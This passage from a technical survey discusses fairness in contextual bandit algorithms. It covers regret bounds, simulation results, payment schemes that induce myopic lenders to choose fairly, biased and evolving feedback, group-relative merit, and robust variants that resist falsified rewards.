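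The analysis also fixes the number of arms, k, so the log² T bound does not show how regret depends on k. Only one arm can be the best for a given viewer, so p is at most 1/k. With the constants that the theorems require, the opening period then grows at least as fast as k⁵, and the proof's bound on the remaining regret grows at least as fast as k⁸. These powers are probably far too pessimistic, but the theorem does not show that fairness among many arms adds little regret. The matching lower bound uses only two arms, so it does not show how the regret added by fairness grows with k either.

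### Smooth rewards and a different rule

The paper also covers merit that varies smoothly with the features without being a weighted sum. The learner then has to estimate an arm's merit from viewers with similar features, which takes far more data when there are many features. The algorithm divides the possible contexts into small cells and keeps a separate active set for each. From time to time it re-estimates the merits and removes arms that are no longer chained to the highest estimate in their cell. Its regret is of the order of

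T^((β + d − αβ)/(2β + d))

up to logarithms, where β measures how smooth the merits are and α how rare close contests are. With β = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is 1/3 for two features and 5/7 for ten. When αβ is at most d, even an unfair learner cannot improve on this order except in the logarithms, so fairness adds almost nothing to the rate. The proof needs one more assumption, which is that an arm falls behind at some minimum rate as the context moves away from the region where it is the best. Without this, the region where an arm is still active could become too thin to provide reliable estimates.

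Dwork's rule that similar people must have similar chances can be harder to learn, even with linear rewards. Xue and colleagues study two arms and measure regret against the best policy that obeys the rule, which leaves out the permanent loss from the rule itself. With d ≥ 4 features, this regret still grows over T rounds as √T + T^((d − 2)/(d − 1)), up to logarithms. For ten features, the larger term is T^(8/9), which is nearly proportional to T. No learner can do better, apart from logarithms, when the distance between two people is the sum of the absolute differences in their features.

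When rewards are linear, a lender following the strict rule has to learn only a list of weights for each arm. Under Dwork's rule, the best way to raise approval chances across the boundary between good and bad risks depends on how many applicants are near each part of the boundary. The lender therefore has to learn a whole function along the boundary.

### What the simulations found

*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* reports simulations with genuine rewards. The linear test has ten arms and ten features, the smooth test has four arms and two features, and both run for 5,000 rounds. A third test assigns 6,497 real wines to three imaginary sales agents using 11 chemical measurements. A round counts as unfair if an arm was more likely to be chosen than another arm that was at least as good for that round's context. The table shows averages over ten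 runs.

| Test | Method | Regret | Unfair rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fair OLS | 425 | 12 |
| Linear | UCB | 319 | 352 |
| Linear | Highest estimate | 625 | 785 |
| Linear | OLS with forced trials | 853 | 1,083 |
| Linear | Uniform choice | 11,413 | 0 |
| Smooth | Fair algorithm | 345 | 0.1 |
| Smooth | Ordinary algorithm | 413 | 939 |
| Smooth | Uniform choice | 2,083 | 0 |
| Wine | Fair OLS | 1,077 | 168 |
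| Wine | UCB | 667 | 693 |
| Wine | Uniform choice | 2,147 | 0 |

In the linear test, Fair OLS has a third more regret than UCB but about 97 percent fewer unfair rounds. UCB picks one arm with certainty, so its unfair rounds are those in which it doesn't pick the best arm. Nearly all of Fair OLS's regret comes from about the first 170 rounds, when it chooses uniformly. Uniform choice adds 2.28 regret per round in this test, or about 390 over that period, which leaves only about 35 for the other 4,830 rounds.

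This opening period is far too short for the theorem to apply. With ten arms, the theorem's constants would require more than 300,000 rounds of uniform choice, but the whole test has 5,000. The simulated algorithm therefore has no proven guarantee, and its 12 unfair rounds (standard deviation 20 across runs) exceed what the guarantee would allow. The test is also easy, because the noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.05, while a single feature can change an arm's reward by up to 4.

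The wine test is harder, and Fair OLS loses about 60 percent more than UCB. The test also violates one of the paper's assumptions. The economy agent earns more from poor wines and the premium agent more from good ones, and their profits always add up to 2. The middle agent's profit is the product of the other two, so it is never strictly the highest. For wines with a quality score of 6, all three agents earn exactly 1, and the strict rule requires choosing among them uniformly at random. The count of unfair rounds leaves out these ties because it ignores profit differences below 0.01.

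## Whether short-sighted choosers can be paid to play fairly

The methods described so far work only if the lender follows them. A myopic lender won't, because drawing lots lowers today's expected return and helps only later lenders. The principal (the platform or regulator) can change this only by offering money. Kannan and colleagues calculate how much it must pay, which depends mainly on whether it can see how the loans turn out.

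In each round, the principal announces a payment for each applicant, which may be zero, but pays only the amount for the applicant the lender picks. Payments and rewards are in the same units, and the lender adds them together, so a payment of 0.15 exactly makes up for an average reward that is 0.15 lower.

### When the principal sees everything

Suppose first that the principal sees the same history as the lender, so it can calculate the confidence intervals and find the top chain, the set that FairBandits would draw from. Kannan and colleagues' scheme, Fair-Payments, draws one applicant from this chain uniformly at random and offers the lender a payment only for choosing that applicant. The payment equals the highest average minus that applicant's average.

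Applicants A, B and C again have averages of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 and are all in one chain. The principal draws each with a one-in-three chance. If it draws A, it offers nothing, because the lender picks A anyway. If it draws B, it offers 0.15, and if it draws C, it offers 0.30. The average payment is 0.15 a round.

Every paid choice in this scheme is an exact tie, since the payment raises B's value to the lender to 0.70, the same as A's. Kannan and colleagues assume that a lender facing a tie picks the applicant with the highest payment, here B. A lender who always broke ties in favour of A would never choose anyone else. The assumption is harmless because a slightly larger payment removes the tie. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024), which studies payments without a fairness rule, adds 1/T to each payment, so the extra cost over T rounds is at most 1.

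The payments compensate the lender for choosing at random, so by its own averages it does exactly as well as if it had chosen A every time. The principal bears the whole cost of fairness. Each payment is at most the distance from the top of the chain to the bottom, which is at most k interval widths. This distance also limits FairBandits' loss in each round, so the total payment has the same bound as FairBandits' regret, which is of order √(k³T) up to logarithmic factors, provided δ is small.

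If the averages equal the true means and δ = 0.05, the chain in the example breaks after about 5,733 rounds. By then the principal has paid about 860, where 1 is the reward from a fully repaid loan. After that it pays nothing, because A is the only applicant left. For the ten applicants whose means are a thirtieth apart, the principal would pay about 82,700.

The printed algorithm recalculates the chain from all the applicants in every round, but the proof of the cost bound assumes that the chain only shrinks. In the basic model, the principal can ensure this by never readmitting anyone, as FairBandits does. When applicants have individual features, the principal has to recalculate the chain. For this case, Kannan and colleagues use ridge-regression intervals and get a total cost of order d√(k³T) for d features.

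### When the principal sees only who got the loan

A principal such as an outside regulator may know who received each loan but not what the lender earned from it. It can still calculate the width of each applicant's interval, which depends only on the number of loans, but it does not know where the interval lies.

The principal can still make a round fair by paying enough to determine the lender's choice. Kannan and colleagues call an offer "peaked" if the payment for one applicant exceeds the payment for every other by at least 1. Averages lie between 0 and 1, so the lender always takes that applicant. If the principal draws an applicant uniformly at random and offers 1 for that applicant alone, everyone has the same chance of being chosen. But this costs as much as the best possible loan earns, and the principal learns nothing, because the lender would have made the same choice whatever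 the averages were.

A smaller payment is not safe. Suppose the principal draws one of three applicants and offers 0.6. Applicant P always returns 0.4, applicant Q returns 0.39 or 0.41 with equal probability, and applicant R always returns 1. When the principal draws P, the lender values P at 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as R, and the tie-breaking rule gives P the loan. When it draws Q and Q's average is slightly below 0.4, the lender values Q at less than 1 and picks R. P then has a one-in-three chance of the loan while Q has none, although their means are equal. In any round, Q's average is below 0.4 with probability at least 1/4, so the scheme breaks the rule for any δ below 1/4.

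A similar example exists for every offer that is not peaked, even if the principal randomizes the amount. In the first round the principal knows nothing about the applicants, so it cannot rule out the example in which its offer fails, and the offer must be peaked. A peaked offer reveals nothing, so the principal still knows nothing in later rounds and must make a peaked offer in each of them. With three or more applicants, perfect fairness therefore costs at least 1 per round, or T in total. Over the 5,733 rounds in which a fully informed principal would pay 860, this one pays at least 5,733, and it can never stop paying. The lenders choose uniformly in every round, so the reward they lose also grows in proportion to T.

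### Why two applicants are cheaper

In that example, the unfairness between P and Q arises because R wins the loan that the principal meant for Q. With only two applicants, there is no third person to win the loan. The lender turns down a payment only if the other applicant's average is higher by more than the payment, so if the lender refuses a large enough payment, the other applicant must be better.

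Kannan and colleagues' scheme for two applicants uses this fact. In each round, the principal picks an applicant by coin toss and offers the lender a payment for choosing that applicant, equal to the combined width of the two intervals. If the lender ever picks the other applicant, the principal permanently stops paying.

While the two averages differ by less than the payment, the lender follows the coin, and each applicant has a chance of one half. Once they differ by more, the lender always picks the applicant with the higher average. A gap of half the payment would be enough to prove that this applicant is better, because that equals the sum of the two radii. The larger gap also keeps the choice stable after the payments stop, because the weaker applicant's average no longer changes and the stronger applicant's average cannot fall below it as long as the intervals are valid.

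The payments shrink roughly as 1/√t, so they total about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is still far more than a fully informed principal would pay. With means of 0.70 and 0.55, δ = 0.05 and the FairBandits intervals, the lender first refuses after about 8,400 loans to each applicant, and the payments total about 4,500. A principal who saw the repayments could stop after about 1,830 loans to each, having paid about 275. The less informed principal pays the same amount whichever applicant it draws, even though the lender would have chosen the favourite without payment.

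### Accepting a limited number of unfair rounds

With three or more applicants, the principal can avoid the cost of order T if it accepts some unfair rounds. Kannan and colleagues call a scheme g-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, all but g rounds are fair. Their algorithm, PlayAll, achieves this with g of order k² ln(k/δ), regardless of the length of the run.

The principal keeps an active set, which at first contains every applicant, and a number x at least as large as the radius of every active applicant's interval. In an ordinary round it runs a procedure called ChainedFair, which draws one of the k active applicants uniformly at random and offers the lender a payment of 4kx to choose that applicant. At first the payment is more than 1, so the lender always accepts. As loans accumulate, x shrinks, and eventually the payment is too small to make the lender choose an applicant whose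 average is far below the best. When the principal draws that applicant, the lender picks someone else.

The refusal starts a search called FindChained:

1. The principal offers nothing. The lender picks the applicant with the highest average, and the principal puts that applicant on a list.
2. It offers 2x for every active applicant not on the list.
3. If the lender picks someone new, that applicant joins the list and keeps the same payment. The principal raises the payment for everyone still off the list by another 2x and repeats this step.
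4. When the lender picks someone already on the list, the search ends. The principal drops everyone who is not on it.

Suppose applicants A, B, C and D have averages of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.10, and x has shrunk to 0.035. In an ordinary round the principal offers 4 × 0.035 × 4 = 0.56. That is not enough to make the lender choose D, who is worth 0.66 to the lender with the payment. The table shows the search that follows, with each applicant's average plus payment.

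| Search round | A | B | C | D | Lender picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.17 | B |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.24 | C |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.31 | C again |

A newcomer joins the list only if their average is at most 2x below that of the last person to join. D's average is further below, and no interval has a radius above x, so D's interval lies entirely below the others. The principal can therefore safely drop D without having seen any repayments.

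The unfair rounds come from two sources. The first arises once the offer is too small for D. The lender then gives D's share of the draws to A, so A has a chance of one half and B and C one quarter each, which is unfair if A and B are equally good. This lasts until the principal draws D, which takes about k rounds on average and, with high probability, no more than about k ln(k/δ). The second source is the search itself, which takes at most k + 1 rounds, with the lender's choice certain in each. Every search removes at least one applicant, so there are fewer than k searches, and with high probability the total number of unfair rounds is at most on the order of k² ln(k/δ). For ten applicants and δ = 0.05, this is about 530, leaving out constants.

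The total payment is of order √(k³T), up to logarithms, as it is for a fully informed principal, but the constants are much larger. For x to reach 0.035 in the example, each applicant needs more than 10,000 loans, even if x is as small as the FairBandits radius. A principal who saw the repayments could drop D after about 135 loans. With ten applicants, the offer stays above 1 for at least the first 230,000 rounds, and during that time PlayAll saves nothing compared with peaked payments.

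Whether a few hundred unfair rounds matter depends on whom they harm. Joseph and colleagues rejected rules that allow a small fraction of unfair rounds, partly because the same people might suffer every time. PlayAll allows a fixed number of unfair rounds instead of a fraction, so they become a negligible share of a long run. But they always favor applicants who already look good over those whose early luck was poor.

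### New applicants in every round

This compromise fails when each group presents a new applicant in every round and the principal sees neither their features nor the rewards. Suppose the principal draws one of three groups and offers the lender 0.50 to choose that group's applicant. The lender predicts a reward of 0.55 from group 1's applicant. The applicants from groups 2 and 3 both have a true merit of 0.05, but the lender predicts 0.051 and 0.049. With the payment, group 2's applicant is worth 0.551 to the lender and gets the loan when group 2 is drawn, while group 3's applicant is worth only 0.549 and loses to group 1's even when group 3 is drawn.

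In the basic model, the principal learns something lasting from a refusal because the same applicants come back. Here the applicants are new each round, and the gap between them may be just large enough for the lender to refuse the next offer. Kannan and colleagues prove that this can happen in every round, even if the principal knows exactly how the lender turns features into predictions. On some problems, each round is either unfair or has an expected cost close to (k − 1)/k, which is two-thirds for three groups. So if either the number of unfair rounds or the total cost grows more slowly than T, the other must grow in proportion to T.

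The proof lets an adversary choose who applies. Kannan and colleagues leave open whether a principal could do better if the applicants' features came from a fixed probability distribution. The results in the last section give some reason for hope, because a lender who chooses directly loses much less by being fair when contexts are random, although that lender could see who had applied.

### Paying for exploration alone

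The idea of paying myopic agents to explore is older than its use for fairness. Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing exploration*, study a principal who wants only high rewards and counts a reward t rounds ahead as worth γᵗ of one today, for some γ below 1. They ask what share ρ of the best possible total the principal can guarantee if it may spend a share b of that total on payments. A pair of shares is achievable on every problem if

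√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ

For γ = 0.9, a principal who pays nothing can guarantee only 10 percent of the best total. Guaranteeing 75 percent takes payments of about 20 percent of that total, and guaranteeing nearly all of it takes about 90 percent. Unlike the average payment in Fair-Payments, these shares do not shrink over time, because discounting makes the early rounds count most. All future rounds together are worth only about ten of today's, so the principal cannot spread the payments for learning over many rounds.

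Frazier and colleagues' method lets the agent choose freely with some probability and otherwise pays the agent to make the choice a far-sighted planner would make. Steele (2015) reports in *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds* that this random switching gives the best return on especially hard problems. A principal bound by δ-fairness cannot save money this way. If it left the lender free in a tenth of the rounds and used Fair-Payments in the rest, the average payment would fall from 0.15 to 0.135, but A's chance would be 0.4, while B and C would have 0.3 each. Only a rule that tolerates small differences, such as Kontalexi's with ε = 0.1, would allow this.

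Work on hidden rewards helps explain why perfect fairness requires such large payments when the principal sees only the agent's choices. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) assumes nearly the same agent as Kannan and colleagues, one who maximizes average reward plus payment and whose rewards the principal cannot see. The principal in this paper earns its own reward from each choice and has no fairness rule. Over the run, it does only about √(kT) worse than a principal who always knows the smallest sufficient payment.

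A principal that cannot see the agent's rewards can find out what it must pay by trial. In the simpler setting of *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, where the agent knows its own mean rewards, the principal runs a binary search. It offers an amount for one arm, then offers less if the agent accepts or more if the agent refuses, halving the range of possible amounts each time. For 10,000 rounds, this takes 14 trials per arm, so hidden rewards are not very expensive in themselves. But the agent's choice during a search depends on its averages, so two equally good applicants can have very different chances of being chosen. Perfect fairness does not allow even one such round.

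*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) gives a payment scheme for a continuum of arms where similar arms have similar rewards and there is no fairness rule. Its total payments grow more slowly than T. A fair principal could not use the scheme, because the arms in a continuum all stay chained.

### Later payments aimed at fairness

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) studies a government that pays firms to hire. Each of N firms hires one worker from a pool of candidates, based on the candidates' features and the record of all earlier hires. The two groups are equally skilled, but firms estimate a separate formula for each. If the first few minority workers do badly by chance, later firms may never hire another. Komiyama and Noda prove that this is a real risk when each pool has one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates,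 which means at least ten for 1,000 firms.

The basic subsidy pays a firm the difference between the top of the hired worker's confidence interval and the firm's prediction for that worker. Firms then behave as if following UCB, and the total subsidy and the regret are both of order √N, up to logarithmic factors. A "hybrid" version pays only while this difference is above a threshold. After that, firms have enough data to keep learning without help, because the majority candidates are sometimes weak and a firm then hires the minority candidate without a subsidy. Regret is still of order √N, but the total subsidy grows only as a power of log N.

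This is much cheaper than any scheme from Kannan and colleagues, partly because its fairness goal is weaker. Under either subsidy, a firm hires one candidate with certainty, so one of two equally good candidates has no chance that day. Komiyama and Noda count hiring as fair if firms choose the best candidates in the long run, which in their model also ends the neglect of the minority. Under δ-fairness, the principal must keep paying even after the learning sustains itself, in every round in which the evidence leaves two or more candidates chained and the lender prefers one of them.

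Komiyama and Noda also consider the Rooney Rule, which needs no payments. The rule began in American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In their model, a firm interviews two finalists and learns something new about each. The rule prevents lasting neglect of the minority, but it can shut out a second strong majority candidate, and this loss continues as long as the rule does. In their simulations, ending the rule after 100 of 1,000 rounds gave lower regret and fairer hiring.

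Other schemes change who pays or who receives the money. *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2024) simulates a planner who taxes firms according to their profits and the fairness of their prices, and spends the revenue on subsidies for consumers. Fairness here means that two groups are about equally likely to buy, which is closer to statistical parity than to merit. The scheme pays for itself, whereas Kannan and colleagues do not say where the principal's money comes from. In *Strict Fairness at What Cost?* (2026), the principal adds to the pay of workers who would otherwise envy a colleague's contract. Fair-Payments instead pays the lender and gives nothing to an applicant who loses the draw.

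### Whether people respond exactly to money

All of Kannan and colleagues' schemes rely on lenders who value a payment of 0.15 the same as an expected reward of 0.15. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) extends Frazier and colleagues' model to agents who value money differently. For example, a professional photographer may be much less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera for a discount. In the simplest version, a payment of c is worth r × c to an agent, and r varies between agents.

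Fairness is sensitive to this variation. If half the lenders value money at half the assumed rate, the usual payments for B and C are too small to sway them, and they always choose A. A's overall chance rises to two-thirds, and B and C have one-sixth each. Doubling the payments would restore equality at twice the cost. But if a tenth of lenders do not respond to money at all, A's chance is at least 0.4, and no payment can make the round fair as long as A and B may still be tied.

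Prejudice has a similar effect. Kannan and colleagues cite discrimination by Airbnb hosts as one reason to study the problem, but the lenders in the model have no prejudice. A host who would give up 0.2 to avoid a certain guest needs to be paid 0.2 more than the formula provides, so the principal would underpay most where discrimination is strongest.

Occasional mistakes do the most harm in schemes where the principal learns from refusals. Suppose a lender ignores the payment once in 1,000 rounds. In the scheme for two applicants, the principal would soon treat such a slip as proof that one applicant is better and stop paying. The lender might then shut out an equally good applicant forever. In the search with four applicants, if the lender picked A again by mistake in the second round, the principal would permanently drop B, C and D.

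Liu and Ratliff handle mistakes by repeating the search several times and taking the median result. This works if mistakes become rarer over time, but it raises the bound on the principal's shortfall from about √(kT) to about k^(1/3) T^(2/3). In a fair scheme, each repetition would also add unfair rounds. Peaked payments avoid the search, but they are not perfectly fair if the lender's mistakes favour A. The difference in chances is then as large as the rate of mistakes, which would satisfy a rule with a tolerance of ε = 0.001 but not δ-fairness.

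A principal could also try to influence lenders with information instead of money, by showing them only part of the history or by recommending an applicant. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, show how this can fail when agents have private information. In their example, the first option turns out well, and half of later agents privately know it. The principal cannot tell who knows, so it cannot recommend the untried second option in a way that suits everyone, and it may never learn whether that option is better. More elaborate messages can solve this example, but on some other problems they fail if agents choose options that are only approximately the best. In Kannan and colleagues' model, every lender sees the whole history, so the principal has nothing to withhold.

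Payments may also face legal or ethical limits, as *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) notes of paying for exploration in general. Where they are allowed, the principal could try to learn how lenders respond to them. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) estimates an agent's hidden rewards from its choices under different payments, and tolerates wrong choices if they are rare enough. The method might also detect a prejudiced host, who would choose as if some guests were worth less. But the principal can learn this only from offers that the host might refuse, and with three or more guests, those are the offers that can make a round unfair.

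## Whether measured reward is a sound basis for merit

Payments can at best make a lender follow the strict rule. Whether that rule treats applicants fairly depends on the reward, because the rule ranks people only by reward. Joseph and colleagues write that in their setting "the quality of an arm is clear: its expected reward". This is easier to accept when the arms are advertisements than when they are people.

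An accurately measured reward can still reflect past injustice. Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a group whose members acquired fewer skills because they had less financial support. If members of such a group repay loans less often as a result, a lender with perfect records can stop lending to them and still satisfy δ-fairness. Kannan and colleagues concede this limit and describe their rule as aligned with "(apparent) meritocracy".

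The separate formulas that Joseph and colleagues give each group solve only part of this problem. They can correct how a college interprets the test scores of applicants who could afford tutors, but they cannot correct the reward the college is trying to predict. If the reward is college grades, and poorer students get lower grades because they work night shifts, an accurate formula will predict those lower grades and the rule will treat them as lower merit.

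### How biased ratings certify the wrong order

The recorded rewards may also be wrong. Suppose a home-rental platform uses hosts' ratings of guests, from 0 to 1, as the reward. Honest ratings would average 0.60 for group 1 and 0.65 for group 2, but hosts lower every group 2 guest's rating by 0.15. The recorded averages therefore settle near 0.60 and 0.50.

If the platform uses FairBandits with δ = 0.05, and the averages equal these values, the confidence intervals separate after about 4,480 stays by each group, at about 0.55 to 0.65 for group 1 and 0.45 to 0.55 for group 2. Each interval contains the mean of the recorded ratings, as expected from Hoeffding's inequality, but group 2's interval excludes its true mean. The platform permanently drops group 2, the better group, and every later round is unfair. With honest ratings, the platform would have needed about 20,300 stays by each group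 to learn that group 2 was better.

More data cannot correct this mistake, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The allowance δ doesn't cover it either, since δ limits the chance that random variation misleads the algorithm, and the bias is present in every run. Based on its measured rewards, the platform would appear to gain 0.10 per round by excluding group 2, when it actually loses 0.05.

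The platform cannot detect the error from the ratings alone. It would see the same ratings if hosts were honest and group 2's true mean were 0.50, in which case dropping group 2 would be correct. A method that had to be fair in both cases could favour neither group, so it would have to keep choosing between them with equal probability forever. To do better, the platform needs an assumption about how recorded rewards relate to true ones.

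### Estimating the bias and removing it

Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, assume that all groups have the same average true reward. In one of their examples, a lender soon sees an applicant's down payment, which is biased against one group, but learns only years later whether the applicant repaid the loan. They model the recorded reward as the true reward plus a bias that depends on the applicant's group and features, and they measure regret using only the true reward.

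Their algorithm estimates a reward formula for each arm and an average formula for each group. It corrects the prediction for an applicant from the disadvantaged group by subtracting that group's average prediction for someone with the same features and adding the other group's. Suppose the prediction from the recorded data is 0.50 for such an applicant, and the average predictions for those features are 0.45 in the applicant's group and 0.60 in the other. The corrected prediction is 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.60 = 0.65.

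In round t, the algorithm picks an arm uniformly at random with probability 1/t^(1/3), which it does in about 700 of the first 10,000 rounds. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest corrected upper confidence bound. Its regret, measured by true reward, is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. It is not δ-fair even with respect to the corrected rewards, because it picks one arm with certainty before there is enough evidence to tell the arms apart.

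Schumann and colleagues compare this method with a chained-interval algorithm that treats the recorded rewards as accurate. In simulations with a large bias, the chained-interval algorithm chose the affected group less often and had high true regret. With more arms, long chains made it draw uniformly from nearly all of them, so it chose the two groups more equally, but its regret rose sharply.

A test on family incomes in the Philippines shows how much depends on the assumption of equal averages. The arms were ten classes of households, divided by the age and sex of the head, and the reward was household income. Households headed by women often had higher incomes, which Schumann and colleagues attribute mainly to women working abroad. Their method brought the share of choices going to households headed by men close to one half. But if their explanation is right, the method removed a real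 income difference as though it were an error in the data. Schumann and colleagues describe the test as illustrative only.

Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of a person's features and does not depend on their group, but that the recorded evaluation does depend on group. Any difference between groups' evaluations that the features cannot explain must then be bias. This assumption rules out the group-specific formulas that Joseph and colleagues allow, under which the same difference could be genuine.

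Even with this assumption, correcting the bias can increase regret substantially. Gaucher and colleagues design an elimination method with worst-case regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, up to logarithms, and prove that for some sets of choices no method can do much better. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this means regret of 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for the usual √T. On easier problems, correcting the bias adds little to the difficulty.

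### Ranking people within their own group

Grazzi and colleagues compare each candidate's expected reward only with those of others in the same group. A candidate's relative rank is the proportion of their group whose expected reward is no higher than theirs. A policy is "group meritocratic fair" if it always chooses the candidate with the highest relative rank.

Suppose merit is spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9 in group 1 and from 0.2 to 0.7 in group 2. Today's candidate from group 1 has merit 0.70, and the candidate from group 2 has merit 0.60. The group 1 candidate is better than 60 percent of group 1, and the group 2 candidate is better than 80 percent of group 2, so the policy chooses the group 2 candidate. δ-fairness forbids this, because the group 1 candidate has the higher expected reward.

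A constant bias does not affect these ranks. If every recorded reward in group 2 fell by 0.15, each member would keep the same position in the group. The platform in the rating example could therefore rank guests within each group without knowing the size of the bias, provided it had features that distinguished them.

Grazzi and colleagues' algorithm, Fair-Greedy, estimates the reward formula from the earlier half of its data. It then applies this formula to all the candidates from the later half to estimate how each current candidate ranks within their own group. It chooses the candidate with the highest estimated rank and needs no separate exploration, because every group regularly produces a candidate near its own top.

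Fair-Greedy's fair regret, which adds up the shortfalls in relative rank, is of order K³ + √(dT) over T rounds for K groups and d features, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that candidates from different groups are independent and that merit varies continuously within each group. Fair-Greedy acts on its estimates from the start, so early luck can make it favour the wrong candidate. It approaches the fair policy over time but does not guarantee fairness in every round.

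Under these assumptions, the fair policy chooses each group equally often on average, because a random member of any group is equally likely to have any rank. In an experiment with US census data, Grazzi and colleagues used estimated income as the reward and drew ten candidates per round from the six largest ethnic groups. Fair-Greedy selected about the same percentage of the candidates it saw from each group, while two methods that maximized reward selected smaller percentages from four of the groups.

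This policy keeps losing reward even with full information. With the two groups in the example, it loses about 0.035 per round compared with always choosing the better candidate. Whether that loss is justified depends on why the groups differ. If group 1 has higher merit because of past injustice, ranking within groups prevents the injustice from determining who gets chosen. But if its members are better prepared for reasons nobody considers unjust, the policy passes over stronger candidates for weaker ones.

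### When past choices change the evidence

A bias can change over time. People may prefer candidates who resemble them, and the people they hire later help choose others. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models this by multiplying each group's true mean by a factor that depends on the group's share of past hires and never falls as that share grows. The true means stay fixed, but the hiring committee sees only the biased ratings.

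Suppose a group's average rating is its true mean multiplied by its share of the people hired. Group 1 has a true mean of 0.4 and group 2 has a true mean of 0.6, but the committee starts with 100 people from group 1 and 10 from group 2. The average ratings are then 0.4 × 100/110 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 10/110 = 0.05, so group 1 looks far better. If the committee keeps choosing group 1, the difference grows. If it hires equally from both, the shares move closer together, and after 170 hires from each group the average ratings for new hires are equal. If equal hiring continues, group 2 gets the higher ratings from then on.

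Faw and colleagues prove that UCB's regret can grow in proportion to T in this setting. Their method hires from all the remaining groups in turn, compares their ratings, and drops groups whose ratings trail the best by a large enough margin. If the run is long enough, its regret grows only with the logarithm of T, even though the committee never sees an unbiased rating. A uniform draw also keeps the remaining groups' shares nearly equal, so it should offer similar protection, although their proof covers only taking turns. Equal treatment is fair in itself, and here it also makes the evidence more accurate, because the same factor applies to every group with the same share. It would not remove a fixed prejudice against one group.

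Past choices can also change merit itself. Tang, Ho and Liu (2020) point out in *Fair Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions* that a group's ability to repay may depend on how often lenders have approved its applications. In their model, each group's mean reward is an unknown function of its share of past choices, with recent choices counting most.

Tang and colleagues show that when a group's mean reward depends on how often it is chosen, standard methods, including UCB and Thompson sampling, can have regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. In one example, a group chosen with probability p has a mean reward of 1/(1 + p). If their fairness term is ignored, a learner with four groups earns an average of 0.5 per round by always choosing the same group and 0.8 by choosing uniformly at random.

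The algorithm keeps the same choice probabilities for a whole phase. It ignores rewards from the first part of the phase, while the effects of earlier choices fade, and measures rewards from the rest. Its regret is of order K × T^(2/3) for K groups, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that order. The objective includes a separate measure of how each group is faring, so the lender also needs an outside body, such as an auditor, to report that measure.

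If lending raises a group's merit, δ-fairness can permit a lender to act on a self-fulfilling judgement of merit. Suppose a group's mean is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of recent loans. If group 1 has received 80 percent of those loans, the means are 0.82 and 0.58. Equal lending would bring both towards 0.70, but a lender who drops group 2 moves them towards 0.90 and 0.50. δ-fairness allows this because group 1 has the higher mean in every round.

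*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* describes a 2017 extension that applies the strict rule to long-term rewards instead of immediate ones. The extension would not help group 2, because the lender earns more in the long run by lending only to group 1.

### Falsified rewards and hidden unfairness

A little deliberate falsification of measured rewards can cause unfairness in proportion to T without changing the order of regret. The proof in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* uses two arms that are equally good for some range of contexts.

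Suppose two video creators are equally good for one type of viewer that makes up a tenth of the audience. An attacker lowers the second creator's early results with these viewers, and the algorithm stops showing that creator to them. Over a million rounds, this produces about 100,000 unfair rounds but no regret, because either creator would have earned the same reward. If the second creator were better by 0.0001 per round, the total regret would still be only about 10. The attack does not distort the estimates for other viewers, so regret for them grows at its usual rate.

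Like attacks on other elimination methods, this attack needs only a small budget because the algorithm makes lasting decisions based on little early data. Its opening period grows only as a power of log T. An attacker with a similar budget can also target contexts where the arms clearly differ, which makes both regret and the number of unfair rounds grow in proportion to T.

The robust version of Fair OLS restores the guarantee for linear rewards by making two changes. It lengthens the opening period by an amount proportional to C, the total falsification it must withstand, and adds a multiple of C/t to the threshold for treating two arms differently in round t. This works for the same reason as adding C/n to the radius in the basic model. Regret rises from order log² T to order log² T + C, which is the best possible order for a fair learner. The algorithm requires an upper bound on C in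 advance, and the paper leaves open how to adapt without one.

The simulated attacks had a budget of 200 over 10,000 rounds. In the linear test, the attacker tried to make five of the ten arms appear to have an expected reward of −4. The arms' true rewards average about 0, so the budget was enough to falsify only about 50 results. Fair OLS still did much worse than without the attack, while the robust version had much lower regret and fewer unfair rounds. In the smooth test, the attacker targeted two of the four arms. The ordinary fair algorithm's regret and unfair rounds grew roughly in proportion to time, while the robust version had the lowest regret of the methods tested.

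In the wine-brokerage study, the attacker set the recorded profits of the economy and premium agents to zero until the budget ran out. This made the middle agent look attractive, although its true profit is never strictly the highest. The attack raised regret and unfairness for the ordinary methods, but the robust versions were much more stable.

These results support the idea behind the wider thresholds, but the theorem does not cover the linear test. With the theorem's constants, a budget of 200 would require more than ten million rounds of uniform choice before the robust algorithm could favour anyone. The tests must therefore use much smaller constants, for which there is no proof.

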